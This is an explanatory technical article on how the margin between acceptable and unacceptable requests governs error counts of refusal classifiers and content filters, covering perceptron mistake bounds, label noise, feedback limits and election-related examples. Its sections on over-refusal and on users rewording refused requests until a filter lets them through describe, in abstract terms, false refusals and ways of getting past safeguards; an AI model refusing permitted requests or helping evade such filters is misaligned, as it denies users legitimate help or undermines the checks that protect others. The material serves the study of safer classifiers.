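# How the margin between acceptable and unacceptable behavior governs a learner's error count

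## What the margin is and which errors it concerns

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, and the margin measures how far a case lies from the line where the classifier changes its answer. Here the classes are acceptable and unacceptable, and the cases are requests to a chatbot, posts on a website, or actions that an AI agent is about to take on someone's computer. When acceptable and unacceptable cases lie close together, a system makes more errors while learning to tell them apart.

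During a mayoral election, one user asks a chatbot what critics of the current mayor say about her record, and another asks for a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against her. The first request is for ordinary civic information. The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, includes nearly the same request as the second as an example to decline (OpenAI, 2025). A filter that treats the whole topic the same way will either wrongly block the question or wrongly allow the letter.

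Two requests like these, nearly alike but on opposite sides of the line, form a boundary pair. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, built 1,539 pairs on political subjects for testing. The requests in each pair share a subject and differ only in intent. One pair consists of a question about the Australian Border Force's role in the 2020 refugee policy and a request to argue that its enforcement was malicious.

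### One threshold, two kinds of error

Most classifiers give each case a score, which is higher the more unacceptable the case looks, and compare that score with a threshold. The system refuses or blocks whatever scores above the threshold and allows the rest. The decision boundary is the surface where the score equals the threshold.

A chatbot that has learned to refuse has no separate score, but López-Ávila and colleagues treat its probability of refusing as one. Under their ideal policy, this probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the forbidden set. In a trained model, it rises gradually and is already above 0 for some harmless requests near the edge.

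A false refusal (false positive) is an acceptable request or action that the system refuses or blocks. A missed violation (false negative) is an unacceptable one that it allows. Suppose four acceptable requests score 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.62, and four unacceptable ones score 0.40, 0.58, 0.80 and 0.95. If the system refuses everything that scores above 0.50, it makes one false refusal and one missed violation. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 removes the missed violation but adds a second false refusal. Raising it to 0.70 leaves no false refusals but two missed violations. No threshold gets all eight right, because one of the unacceptable requests, at 0.40, scores lower than an acceptable one at 0.62.

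The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes the same trade-off with the ROC curve, which gives the best achievable catch rate for each false alarm rate. Moving the threshold only moves a system along its curve, so reducing both kinds of error requires better scores.

Anthropic faced this trade-off in June 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5. The company first shipped safeguards that users could not see, which it could target narrowly, with very few false refusals. It then decided to make them visible. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so the company warned that keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers (statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

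### Distance in the model's representation

People use "margin" for three different things, called here the representation margin, the label margin and the policy margin.

Inside a model, a request is a list of numbers, x, known as its representation. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The sum, written w·x, is the score, and the threshold is zero. Let y be +1 for an unacceptable request and −1 for an acceptable one. The representation margin of the request is then

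y(w·x)/|w|

where |w| is the length of the weight list, the square root of the sum of its squares. The value is positive when the classifier gets the request right and negative when it gets it wrong, and its size is the distance to the boundary. The division by |w| is there because doubling every weight doubles every score without moving the boundary at all. If the threshold is some number t other than zero, w·x − t takes the place of w·x.

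Suppose the representation has only two numbers, both measured from a middle value of zero. The first records how strongly a request asks for persuasion, and the second how narrowly it targets a particular person or group. Add to the mayoral pair a request for a persuasive speech to a general audience, which OpenAI allows. The speech sits at (1, −1). Classifier A has weights (3, 4), so |w| is 5 and w·x = 3 − 4 = −1. Since y is −1, the margin is 1/5, or 0.2. Classifier B has weights (1, 4), so it relies more on targeting than A does.

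| Request | Representation | y | Margin under A | Margin under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the mayor's record | (−1, −0.5) | −1 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Speech for a general audience | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Letter aimed at the neighbor | (1, 1.5) | +1 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

A classifier's margin on a whole set is its smallest margin on any request in the set, so A has 0.20 and B has 0.73. No other weights give a larger margin than B's on these three requests. Hardt and Recht call this largest value the margin of the dataset, and it limits how many errors the perceptron, an early learning algorithm, can make. If a user rewords the speech so that it sounds slightly more targeted and moves to (1, −0.5), A refuses it (margin −0.20) while B still allows it (margin 0.24).

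A real language model represents each request with thousands of numbers, and its boundary may not be flat, so researchers measure the margin indirectly. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compares a classifier's score with its threshold in three models, before and after an intervention on refusals. Harmful prompts that the models still answered after the intervention had smaller margins on average than those it corrected. Harmless prompts that the models newly refused were closer to the boundary than those they kept answering. Plots of representations in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) also show wrongly refused prompts near the harmful cluster. These plots are weaker evidence because the method behind them selects prompts that are close to the boundary.

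### Distance of the label probability from one half

The label margin of a request x is |η(x) − 1/2|, where η(x), the label probability, is the chance that a labeler picked from many competent ones applying the same policy would call x unacceptable. It does not depend on any model. If 97 labelers in 100 would reject the letter to the neighbor, η is 0.97 and the label margin is 0.47, close to the maximum of one half. If 55 in 100 would reject some other request, its label margin is 0.05. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) defines η as the probability of the label given the case. Its margin assumption, also called the low-noise assumption, limits how many cases may have η near one half.

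The label margin determines the lowest error rate a classifier can reach on a case. If it chooses the more likely label, it will still disagree with a randomly chosen labeler with probability 1/2 minus the label margin. This minimum is 3% for the letter and 45% for the doubtful request, and more training does not lower either figure.

Not every such disagreement is clearly an error. Yadav (2026) notes in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* that a share near one half can reflect a dispute over values, in which case there may be no correct answer for the classifier to miss.

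### Separation in the written policy

The policy margin, which has no formula, is how clearly the written rules separate acceptable from unacceptable behavior before anyone has labeled anything. In the Model Spec, OpenAI draws the line at targeting. It allows a speech for a candidate, but not posts that stir up anti-government feeling among British 18-to-25-year-olds by dwelling on their money worries. This rule is fairly easy to apply as long as the request names its audience.

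Drawing the line is harder when the user is the audience. In another of the company's examples, a 41-year-old father who leans towards one candidate asks the chatbot to change his view. OpenAI wants the chatbot to give general arguments for the other candidate, and it counts both a flat refusal and a one-sided attack on his candidate as violations. The same request can therefore receive acceptable or unacceptable replies, and a classifier that reads only the request cannot tell them apart.

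Some rules depend on facts that a request does not contain. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated October 20, prohibits scaled campaign messaging for or against a candidate but lets campaigns use its tools for planning, translation and everyday writing under human direction. A request to draft one leaflet can be worded the same way whether the staff will print it for a village meeting or feed it to a system that sends out 100,000 versions.

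Ambiguous wording can also make a prompt borderline. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) sorts campaign prompts under a written policy and gives the borderline label to a question about how a campaign could personalize its outreach to individual voters. A model could read the question as a request for advice or as a request to do the personalizing itself.

Companies also draw the line in different places. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists creating campaign content as a legitimate request and deceptive campaigns as forbidden. A classifier trained under one company's rules may be wrong under another's, even if its representation margin is large.

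### When the margins come apart

A case can have a large margin of one kind and a small margin of another. Suppose a user asks which scare tactics past campaigns used on elderly voters. Any labeler would allow this as a history question, so the label margin is near one half. But its wording resembles that of a manipulative request, so a model may well place it next to the boundary.

The best-known examples of this sort, harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, are now dated. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites and found the classic false-refusal suites close to saturated, so they do little to distinguish one model from another. The harmless requests that current models still refuse are probably subtler.

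Conversely, a model can be confident about a comment that divides human raters. Yadav ran a cheap commercial moderation model on 142,658 online comments, each labeled with the share of raters who had called it toxic. One comment thanked somebody "for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain". The model gave it a toxicity probability of 0.96, and 59% of the raters called it toxic. The label margin is therefore only 0.09, while the model's probability is 0.46 away from one half.

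Yadav measured the model's closeness to the boundary as 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is that probability. Across the whole set, this closeness had essentially no rank correlation with the raters' disagreement (−0.04). The sample overrepresented contested comments, and some specialist toxicity models did track disagreement, so the figure applies only to this model on this data. Still, it shows that a model's confidence can't be used as a proxy for the label margin without checking.

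Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image classifiers with human raters, at most ten per picture, on 3,572 pictures of facial expressions. The models were unanimous on 1,195 pictures (33.5%) where the raters split, and split on 186 (5.2%) where the raters were unanimous. A single dissenter counts as a split, which inflates the larger figure, and agreement between models is only a rough proxy for distance from a boundary. Even so, a team that looked for hard cases only where its models disagreed would miss those 1,195 pictures.

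### Error counts and error rates

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of cases, measured on a fixed population. An error count is the total number of errors over a sequence of cases, during which the learner may still be changing.

Anthropic tested its models on 600 election prompts, 300 harmful and 300 legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one. The combined figure does not show whether that error was a false refusal or a missed violation. At the same rate, a million real requests with the same mix and difficulty would produce roughly 1,700 errors.

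For a classifier that no longer changes, the expected error count is the error rate times the volume, but a published rate may measure something other than errors. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never trigger the safety classifiers, which hand flagged requests to an older model. Out of a million sessions, fewer than 50,000 would therefore have at least one handover. The figure does not measure how many of those sessions involved false refusals.

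A classifier's error count and error rate behave differently while it is still learning. Suppose it corrects itself after each error, makes 40 errors in its first 1,000 cases and makes none afterwards. The count stays at 40, while the rate falls from 4% after 1,000 cases to 0.04% after 100,000.

A mistake bound, which is a guaranteed upper limit on the number of mistakes, also rests on different assumptions from a measured error rate. The perceptron's bound holds for any sequence of cases, even one an opponent chose, as long as some boundary of the right shape separates the two classes. A measured rate carries over to new cases only if they come from the same population as the test cases, and users who keep rewording a request until it gets through break that assumption.

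For a team that builds a refusal system, a content filter or a check on an agent's actions, the work runs in this order:

1. Define the margin, and say which of the three it is.
2. Estimate how many errors it implies.
3. Find the borderline cases.
4. Settle their labels.
5. Decide how much of the labeling budget to spend on them.
6. Train the system.
7. Set the thresholds, and decide which cases go to review and when an agent must ask before acting.
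8. Check that errors of both kinds have fallen.

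## How to estimate the number of errors from the margin

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s, learns from one case at a time and changes only when it makes an error. Its mistake bound depends on distances between representations, so "margin" in this section means the representation margin.

### The perceptron algorithm

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with every weight at zero.
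2. Take the next request x and compute its score, w·x. Refuse the request if the score is zero or more, and allow it otherwise.
3. Find out the true label y (+1 for unacceptable, −1 for acceptable).
4. If the decision was wrong, replace w with w + yx. If it was right, leave w alone. Go back to step 2.

After a missed violation, the learner adds the request's representation to the weights, so similar requests score higher next time. After a false refusal, it subtracts the representation, so similar requests score lower.

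The learner sees the three requests from the mayoral example in the order question (−1, −0.5), speech (1, −1), letter (1, 1.5). Its weights start at zero, so the question scores zero and the learner wrongly refuses it. The learner then subtracts the question from the weights, which gives (1, 0.5). The speech now scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the learner wrongly refuses it too, and subtracting it changes the weights to (0, 1.5). The letter scores 2.25, and the learner correctly refuses it. On a second pass, the question scores −0.75 and the speech −1.5, so the learner allows both. It has made two errors and will make no more on these requests.

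The final weight on persuasion is zero, so the classifier uses only targeting. Its margin on the three requests is 0.5, less than classifier B's 0.73, because the perceptron stops updating once it classifies all three correctly, however narrowly.

### Novikoff's bound

Novikoff published the limit on the perceptron's errors in 1962, and *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a short proof. The proof assumes that no representation is longer than R, and that some list of weights u, of length 1, has a margin of at least γ on every request, meaning y(u·x) ≥ γ. The learner doesn't need to know u. M is the number of errors.

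**Each error moves the weights toward u.** We measure this progress by u·w. An update adds yx to w, so u·w grows by y(u·x), which is at least γ. Since u·w starts at zero, it is at least Mγ after M errors.

**The weights grow slowly.** An update changes their squared length from |w|² to |w|² + 2y(w·x) + |x|². The middle term is never positive, because the learner only updates after an error, when w·x has the wrong sign or is zero. The last term is at most R², so after M errors the squared length is at most MR² and the length is at most R√M.

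**These two facts limit M.** Since u has length 1, u·w can't exceed the length of w. So Mγ ≤ R√M, and rearranging gives

M ≤ (R/γ)²

In the mayoral example, the letter has the longest representation, with R² = 3.25, and the largest available margin is 0.73. The perceptron made two errors, and the bound of 6.1 means it can make at most six on these requests, regardless of their order or how many times they are repeated.

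With R = 1, the bound grows quickly as the margin shrinks:

| Margin γ | Most errors possible | As a share of a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1% |

Halving the margin quadruples the bound. The formula doesn't include the number of requests or the number of features (the numbers in each representation). The bound depends only on the ratio of R to γ, so calculating it from a margin of 0.1 also requires knowing R.

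Some sequences cause as many errors as the bound allows. For example, suppose 100 requests of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, so that the label of one gives no information about the rest. However an opponent labels them, some separator has a margin of 0.1 on all 100. The opponent can therefore wait for each decision and then declare the opposite label, which forces 100 errors on any learner that doesn't randomize. A tighter bound requires a further assumption about the cases.

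The proof also assumes a threshold of zero. To let the learner adjust its threshold, people usually give every request an extra feature fixed at 1. This lengthens every representation and, when R = 1, at least doubles the bound.

### When no line separates the cases

Real requests rarely separate this cleanly, because labelers make mistakes and two requests with opposite labels can have nearly the same representation. A second version of the bound covers such data by adding up how far each case falls short of the margin.

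Pick any u of length 1 and any γ. The shortfall of a request is γ − y(u·x), or zero if that is negative. A request on the correct side with distance to spare has no shortfall, one exactly on the line has a shortfall of γ, and one on the wrong side has more. Let D be the sum of the shortfalls over the whole sequence, counting a request again each time it arrives. Wang, Khardon and colleagues (2013), in *Online Learning with Pairwise Loss Functions*, prove that

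M ≤ ((R + √(γD))/γ)²

Only the first step of the earlier proof changes. Each error now increases u·w by at least γ minus the shortfall, so after M errors u·w is at least Mγ − D. The length of w is still at most R√M, so Mγ − D ≤ R√M. Solving for M and rounding up to a simpler expression gives the formula.

Suppose R = 1 and γ = 0.1, and 100 cases lie exactly on the line while all the others are at least 0.1 from it on the correct side. Each of the 100 has a shortfall of 0.1, so D = 10 and √(γD) = 1. The bound is (2/0.1)² = 400, compared with 100 when no case has a shortfall. Part of the increase comes from the rounding, since solving the inequality exactly gives 261.

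Clear cases with the wrong label raise the error bound more than doubtful ones do. A request that lies 0.5 from the line but has the wrong label has a shortfall of 0.6, as much as six requests on the line combined. A hundred such mislabeled requests raise the bound to about 1,190.

A few very close cases, however, add few errors. Suppose five requests in a sequence lie 0.01 from the line, on the correct side, and the rest lie at least 0.1 away. The margin of the set is then 0.01, and Novikoff's bound is 10,000. The second formula allows any γ, and with γ = 0.1 the five shortfalls of 0.09 add up to 0.45, which gives a bound of 146. The smallest margin in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the number of errors, and a team should look at how many cases are close.

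Mohri and Rostamizadeh also give a version that uses the squares of the shortfalls. It is tighter when every shortfall is below γ and looser when all are above it. It gives 144 for the five close requests and 4,900 for the hundred mislabeled ones.

To get an estimate from a labeled sample, a team can fit any linear classifier, scale its weights to length 1, compute D and the resulting bound for several values of γ, and keep the smallest bound. To project the estimate to more traffic, the team must also scale up D. If 1% of a million requests lie on the line, D is 1,000 and the bound is 12,100. The bound then keeps growing with traffic, and the error rate it allows levels off near 1%, the share of requests on the line. In practice, that share depends on the noise conditions covered in the next section.

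### When people alter their requests

People who want an answer will reword a request until it gets through. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *The Strategic Perceptron*. Their motivating examples are job and college applicants, who can polish an application without becoming better qualified. In their model, each person knows the current classifier. If it would reject them, they move their representation the shortest distance that gets them accepted, as long as that distance is at most α. The move doesn't change the true label, and the learner sees only the final representation.

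The ordinary perceptron can fail here, even when the original requests have a clear margin. Ahmadi and colleagues give the positive label to the answer people want, so in this subsection a high score means that a request looks acceptable, and the learner allows anything that scores zero or more. Their example has α = 0.5 and three requests:

| Weights before | Request | True position | Position shown | Decision | Weights after |
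|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A, unacceptable | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | Allowed, wrong | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | B, acceptable | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | Allowed, right | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | C, unacceptable | (−0.5, −1) | (0, −1) | Allowed, wrong | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | B, acceptable | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | Refused, wrong | (1, 0) |

C moves to exactly where B is. After correcting for C, the learner refuses B, which is 0.71 from the new boundary and can't reach it. Correcting for B restores the old weights, so the learner accepts C again. If B and C keep arriving in turn, the learner alternates forever between a missed violation and a false refusal.

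Yet the weights (1, 0.5) would classify A, B and C correctly. B is 0.45 from that boundary and can cross it, while A and C are 0.89 away and can't. Making the threshold adjustable doesn't help either. In a second example from the paper, the learner alternates forever between a threshold that lets a disguised request through and one that refuses everybody.

The strategic perceptron makes two changes. First, it allows a request only if it lies at least α past the line where its score is zero. Anyone who starts between that line and this new threshold will move exactly to the threshold, so the learner knows which requests may have moved. Second, when the learner allows an unacceptable request exactly at the threshold, it shifts the request back by the full α before updating the weights. It can't tell how far the request moved, but shifting it too far back is harmless because that only pushes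 it deeper into the unacceptable side of the true separator.

With these corrections each error still brings the weights closer to the true separator, as in Novikoff's proof. The only difference is that a corrected representation can have length R + α instead of R. The number of errors is therefore at most

(R + α)²|w*|²

where w* is the true separator, scaled so that every unaltered request scores at least 1 or at most −1. On that scale |w*| is 1/γ. With R = 1, a margin of 0.1 and α = 0.5, the bound is 1.5² × 100 = 225, compared with 100 if nobody moves. For the three requests in the table it is 44. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that α is no larger than R, so manipulation of this kind can at most quadruple the bound, even when people can move much further than the margin.

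The figure of 225 applies when the cost of a change depends on the straight-line distance people move. If each feature has its own cost of change, the paper's bound also grows with the number of features. With the same margin and a limit of 0.5 on each of 1,000 features, the bound is about 225,000.

The basic algorithm also needs to know α. Ahmadi and colleagues extend it to an unknown α and to people whose limits differ by up to half the margin. They have no error bound for data that no line separates, and they show examples where their algorithm fails on such data. They leave this problem open, which is a serious gap for content moderation, where clean separation is rare.

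*Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also examines whether people ever stop altering their requests. Its main algorithm corrects the altered requests in the same way, but after every case it recomputes the separator with the largest margin on all the cases seen so far. It makes finitely many errors whenever the original cases have a positive margin. If that margin is also larger than α, the number of manipulations is finite too. The strategic perceptron has no such guarantee on manipulations, and people may manipulate it forever.

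With a margin of 0.1 and α = 0.5, the condition fails. Every linear classifier will either misclassify some request or give somebody a reason to move. That person may well have an acceptable request, since the raised threshold rejects honest requests that fall just short of it.

The assumptions of the 2024 paper are strict:

- The cost of a move is proportional to its distance, and both sides know the rate.
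- Both sides know the direction in which people will move.
- A line separates the unaltered cases, and their representations have limited length.
- The learner finds out the true label after every decision.

Chatbot users meet few of these conditions. They can't see the weights, so they find the boundary by trial and error. Rewording can also change the request itself. A user who asks for a speech to a general audience instead of a letter to manipulate the neighbor has made a new, acceptable request rather than disguised the old one. No one knows α in advance, but a team could estimate it by asking testers to reword refused requests without changing their purpose and measuring how far the representations move.

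### Why the bound is not a forecast

All these formulas give upper limits, and actual error counts can be far lower. With R = 1, a margin of 0.1 and α = 0.5, the general formula that Shen and colleagues prove for their main algorithm gives a limit of about 4,900 errors, while the limit for the strategic perceptron is 225. Yet in their experiments, on data from a lending platform and on synthetic data, the main algorithm made far fewer errors than the perceptron, the opposite of what a comparison of their limits would suggest.

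The bounds don't specify when errors will occur. A learner with a limit of 100 errors may make 90 in its first week, or make its last one after a million requests, when an unusual case arrives. The bounds also count false refusals and missed violations together, so a limit of 100 allows 100 missed violations and no false refusals.

Turning the count into an error rate for new cases takes another assumption, that all cases come independently from one population. Mohri and Rostamizadeh quote a result for this situation. A learner goes through many versions of its weights, and a simple rule picks one of them to keep. With probability 1 − δ, the error rate of that version on new cases is at most

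M/T + 6√(ln(2(T + 1)/δ)/T)

where T is the number of cases seen. For 100 errors in a million cases, at 95% confidence, this gives 2.5%, although the learner erred on only 0.01% of the cases it saw. For 100 errors in 10,000 cases it gives about 23%. A direct measurement on a fresh test set will usually say more about the current error rate.

The bound also depends on which features represent the examples. In the mayoral example, the learner makes at most six errors in total when the targeting feature is included. Without it, the speech and the letter both have a value of 1 on the only remaining feature but have opposite labels, so every classifier that uses only that feature gets one of them wrong each time the pair appears.

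### When refused requests give no feedback

So far the learner has always found out whether its decision was right, but a deployed filter often doesn't. If it refuses the question about the mayor's record, the user leaves, and nothing shows that an answer would have been harmless. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) named this problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, after a taster who must decide whether to bite into each apple or throw it away, and who can find out whether an apple was good only by biting it.

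Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, compare it to a spam filter, whose users rarely check the spam folder. They also state the bound that Helmbold and colleagues proved. Suppose that with full feedback a learner would make at most V missed violations and F false refusals. With feedback only on the requests it allows, a randomized version of that learner can keep the expected number of errors over T requests to at most

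V + 2√(TF)

The perceptron's limit of 100 covers both kinds of error together, so 100 can safely be used for both V and F. Over a million requests, the bound becomes 100 + 2√(100,000,000) = 20,100. Losing half of the feedback raises the bound about two-hundredfold and makes it grow with the number of requests.

The square root arises because the learner has to explore. It must allow a random share p of the requests it would otherwise refuse, to see what happens, and this can cause up to pT missed violations. It discovers each false refusal with probability p, so it makes 1/p of them on average for every one it learns from, or F/p in total. The sum pT + F/p is smallest when p = √(F/T), which is 1% here and makes each term 10,000.

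That approach is a poor choice for a filter against dangerous requests, because it means deliberately answering up to 10,000 requests that the filter judged unacceptable. Showing a sample of refused requests to reviewers takes their time, but it gives the same information without answering any of those requests. If reviewers check a random 10% of refusals and always label them correctly, the expected number of false refusals is at most 100/0.1 = 1,000, and the limit on all errors is 1,100.

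The number of errors that missing feedback adds also depends on the rule to be learned. Suppose exactly one kind of request, out of endlessly many, is unacceptable. A learner can allow everything until its first error, which reveals the rule. Now suppose exactly one kind is acceptable. A learner that refuses by default will never discover which, so it has to keep experimenting, and its errors grow with √T. With full feedback, the two rules are equally easy to learn. Raman and colleagues prove that, when the labels contain no noise, the best achievable number of errors either stays constant, grows with √T or grows in proportion to T. The √T case never occurs with full feedback.

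Later papers have relaxed parts of the setup. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives the first widely applicable method that needs no randomness, with a bound that grows like √(T log T). *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose the order of the cases, as a moderation team can when working through a backlog of posts.

The apple-tasting model still overstates the feedback a chatbot gets from allowed requests, because it assumes that each one reveals its true label. A user who receives the manipulative letter has no reason to report it, and the neighbor may never learn where it came from. Refused users sometimes complain or try again, which gives a little feedback where the model assumes none, but complaints are weak evidence of a mistaken refusal because people with unacceptable requests complain too.

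### From a linear classifier to a language model

A language model is not a perceptron, but engineers often freeze a trained network's internal features and train a linear classifier on them. Rachkovskij, Osipov and colleagues (2026) note in *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* that such features often make classes approximately separable by a line. If the classifier follows the perceptron rule, Novikoff's proof applies to it, and D accounts for any remaining overlap between the classes.

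The proof doesn't apply to fine-tuning the whole network, because each update changes the features and therefore the representation of every request. There is then no fixed u for the weights to approach and no fixed γ, and progress from earlier errors may not last. By analogy, training probably still needs more corrections where acceptable and unacceptable requests lie closer together. The previous section's finding that uncorrected harmful prompts had smaller margins is consistent with this, but it gives no reason to expect that halving the margin of a whole network would quadruple its errors.

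Even with frozen features, the bound applies to updates, which equal errors only if the learner corrects itself after every error. Many teams instead update a filter on a schedule. Suppose a team makes one perceptron correction a week, using one of that week's errors. With R = 1 and a margin of 0.1, the bound guarantees that at most 100 weeks, or almost two years, will contain errors. The bound doesn't limit the number of errors within a week, because a flaw can affect thousands of requests before the team corrects it.

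Rachkovskij and colleagues point out that a perceptron trained in repeated passes over a fixed, separable dataset will stop making errors after at most as many passes as the mistake bound, because each earlier pass contains at least one error. They warn that mistake bounds can be very large. With a margin of 0.01, the bound could mean 10,000 passes.

For a language model, the bound is more useful for comparing options than for predicting the total number of errors. A team can take features from two layers of the same frozen model, fit a linear classifier to each on the same labeled requests, and compute both bounds. If the first layer gives a margin of 0.05 and the second 0.1, both with R = 1, the bounds are 400 and 100. The second layer is then the better one to try first, subject to a test on new requests.

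## Why borderline cases account for so many errors

A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner makes but doesn't specify which cases it gets wrong. Once a classifier works fairly well, many of its errors fall close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, for three reasons. If the classifier's boundary is slightly out of place, it gets the nearest cases wrong first. Labels near the line are often uncertain, so even an ideal classifier disagrees with some labelers there. A large share of all cases may also lie in that region. More training data can move a misplaced boundary but can't settle an uncertain label.

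### A slightly misplaced boundary

Suppose the best linear boundary and the one a learner has found both pass through the origin and differ by an angle of 3 degrees. If no request's representation is longer than 1, the two boundaries can disagree only on requests within sin 3°, or about 0.05, of the best boundary. If the learner reduces the angle to 1 degree, these errors can occur only within about 0.017 of it.

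The same holds for label probabilities. Many classifiers estimate the label probability η and refuse when the estimate reaches one half. The ideal classifier does this with the true η, so it always picks the more likely label. Audibert and Tsybakov base their proofs on the fact that the learner can differ from the ideal classifier only where its estimate is off by at least the label margin. For the letter to the neighbor, with η at 0.97, the estimate would have to be off by at least 0.47. For a request with η at 0.55, an error just over 0.05 is enough. A learner whose estimates are never off by more than 0.05 can therefore differ from the ideal classifier only on requests with η between 0.45 and 0.55.

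### The formula for excess error

Even the ideal classifier disagrees with a randomly chosen labeler with probability 1/2 minus the label margin. A learner that picks the less likely label disagrees with probability 1/2 plus the label margin. The difference is twice the label margin, or |2η − 1|. The learner's excess error is the average of this difference over all requests, counting zero wherever the learner and the ideal classifier agree:

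excess error = E[ |2η(x) − 1| · 1{f(x) ≠ f*(x)} ]

Here f is the learner, f* is the ideal classifier, E is the average over requests, and 1{…} equals 1 when f and f* disagree and 0 when they agree.

A wrong decision on the letter adds 0.94 expected errors, while a wrong decision on the request at 0.55 adds only 0.10. Given 1,000 requests like the second one, the ideal classifier refuses them all and makes 450 errors on average, while a learner that allows them all makes 550. The learner's 1,000 wrong decisions therefore add only 100 expected errors. The other 450 will remain unless the team changes the policy or gives labelers more information.

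Errors near the line therefore add few extra disagreements with labelers, but they can still do a lot of harm. The formula gives every disagreement the same weight, whether the system refused a harmless question or helped somebody hurt a neighbor. Suppose a missed violation does 20 times as much harm as a false refusal, and 45 labelers in 100 would call a request a violation (η = 0.45). Judged by labels alone, the system should allow the request, since the other 55 would. But allowing it does 0.45 × 20 = 9 units of harm on average, about 16 times the 0.55 units from refusing it.

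### The Massart and Tsybakov conditions

How quickly excess error falls with more training data depends on how many requests are doubtful. Learning theorists describe this with two conditions on η.

The Massart condition requires |η(x) − 1/2| ≥ γ for every request x, with some fixed γ above zero, so no request is truly doubtful. As Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019) explain in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings*, η then jumps at the boundary instead of crossing one half gradually. A ban on posts that give the wrong polling date nearly meets this condition, because nearly all labelers would accept a post with the right date and reject one that is a day off.

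The Tsybakov condition allows doubtful requests but limits their share:

P(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ τ) ≤ cτ^β for every τ > 0

With c = 0.4 and β = 1, at most 4% of requests have η within 0.1 of one half, and at most 2% have η within 0.05. With β = 2, halving the distance would cut the limit to a quarter. With β = 0 and c = 1, the condition always holds, so it places no restriction on the requests. The condition allows η to pass through one half gradually, as it probably does under a rule against manipulation, where requests range from ordinary persuasion to exploiting a person's fears. If η rises at a steady rate through one half and requests are spread evenly across that region, β is 1.

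A larger β reduces the bound on excess error because it limits how many requests lie close enough to the boundary for a small estimation error to change the learner's decision. Suppose the learner's estimates of η are off by at most δ. It can then disagree with the ideal classifier only where the label margin is at most δ, which is true of at most a fraction cδ^β of requests. Each disagreement raises the probability of error on that request by at most 2δ, so the excess error is at most 2cδ^(1+β). With c = 0.4, β = 1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.2%. Halving δ cuts the bound to a quarter of that, 0.05%, whereas with β = 0 it would only cut the bound in half.

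A learner that looks for a good boundary without estimating η everywhere has a different rate. Let ε be its excess error, and p the share of requests on which it disagrees with the ideal classifier. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The learner compares candidate boundaries by their errors on n labeled requests. Only the requests where two candidates disagree affect the comparison, so chance blurs it by about √(p/n). The learner can't reliably reject a boundary whose excess error is smaller than that.
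2. Disagreement is cheap only on doubtful requests, and the Tsybakov condition limits their number. A boundary with a small ε therefore can't disagree on many requests: p is at most a constant times ε^(β/(1+β)).
3. Putting this p into ε = √(p/n) and solving for ε gives an excess error proportional to n^(−(1+β)/(2+β)).

| β | Excess error shrinks like | Labels needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
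| 0 (no condition) | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times as many |
| 3 | n^(−4/5) | 18 times as many |
| Massart condition | n^(−1) | 10 times as many |

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) prove in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* that this is the best possible rate, up to a constant. Their full result replaces n with n/d, where d measures how flexible the set of candidate boundaries is. For linear boundaries with an adjustable threshold, d is the number of features plus one. The best earlier guarantee had an extra logarithmic factor, and for twenty years nobody knew whether a better algorithm could remove it. Their algorithm removes it by splitting the cases into regions by noise level and limiting the errors in each region separately.

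Audibert and Tsybakov show that a learner can beat even the n^(−1) rate if β is large and η changes smoothly enough from one case to the next. But their rates worsen quickly as the number of features grows, so they give little reassurance about language models, which use thousands of features.

All these rates assume that the ideal classifier is among the candidates. A filter that lacks a feature it needs, such as how narrowly a request targets one person, won't reach the ideal error rate however large β is. The rates also cover only excess error, which leaves out errors that the ideal classifier makes too.

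### An invented example with a million requests

In a hypothetical example, a system handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 2% are borderline. It gets 20% of the borderline requests wrong and 0.05% of the rest. That makes 4,000 errors on the 20,000 borderline requests and 490 on the other 980,000, so borderline requests account for 89% of the 4,490 errors.

Borderline requests cause most of the errors only if their share of traffic multiplied by their error rate is larger than the same product for all other requests.

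| Change | Borderline errors | Other errors | Borderline share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 490 | 89% |
| Error rate elsewhere is 0.5% | 4,000 | 4,900 | 45% |
| Only 0.2% of requests are borderline | 400 | 499 | 44% |
| Borderline error rate is 2% | 400 | 490 | 45% |
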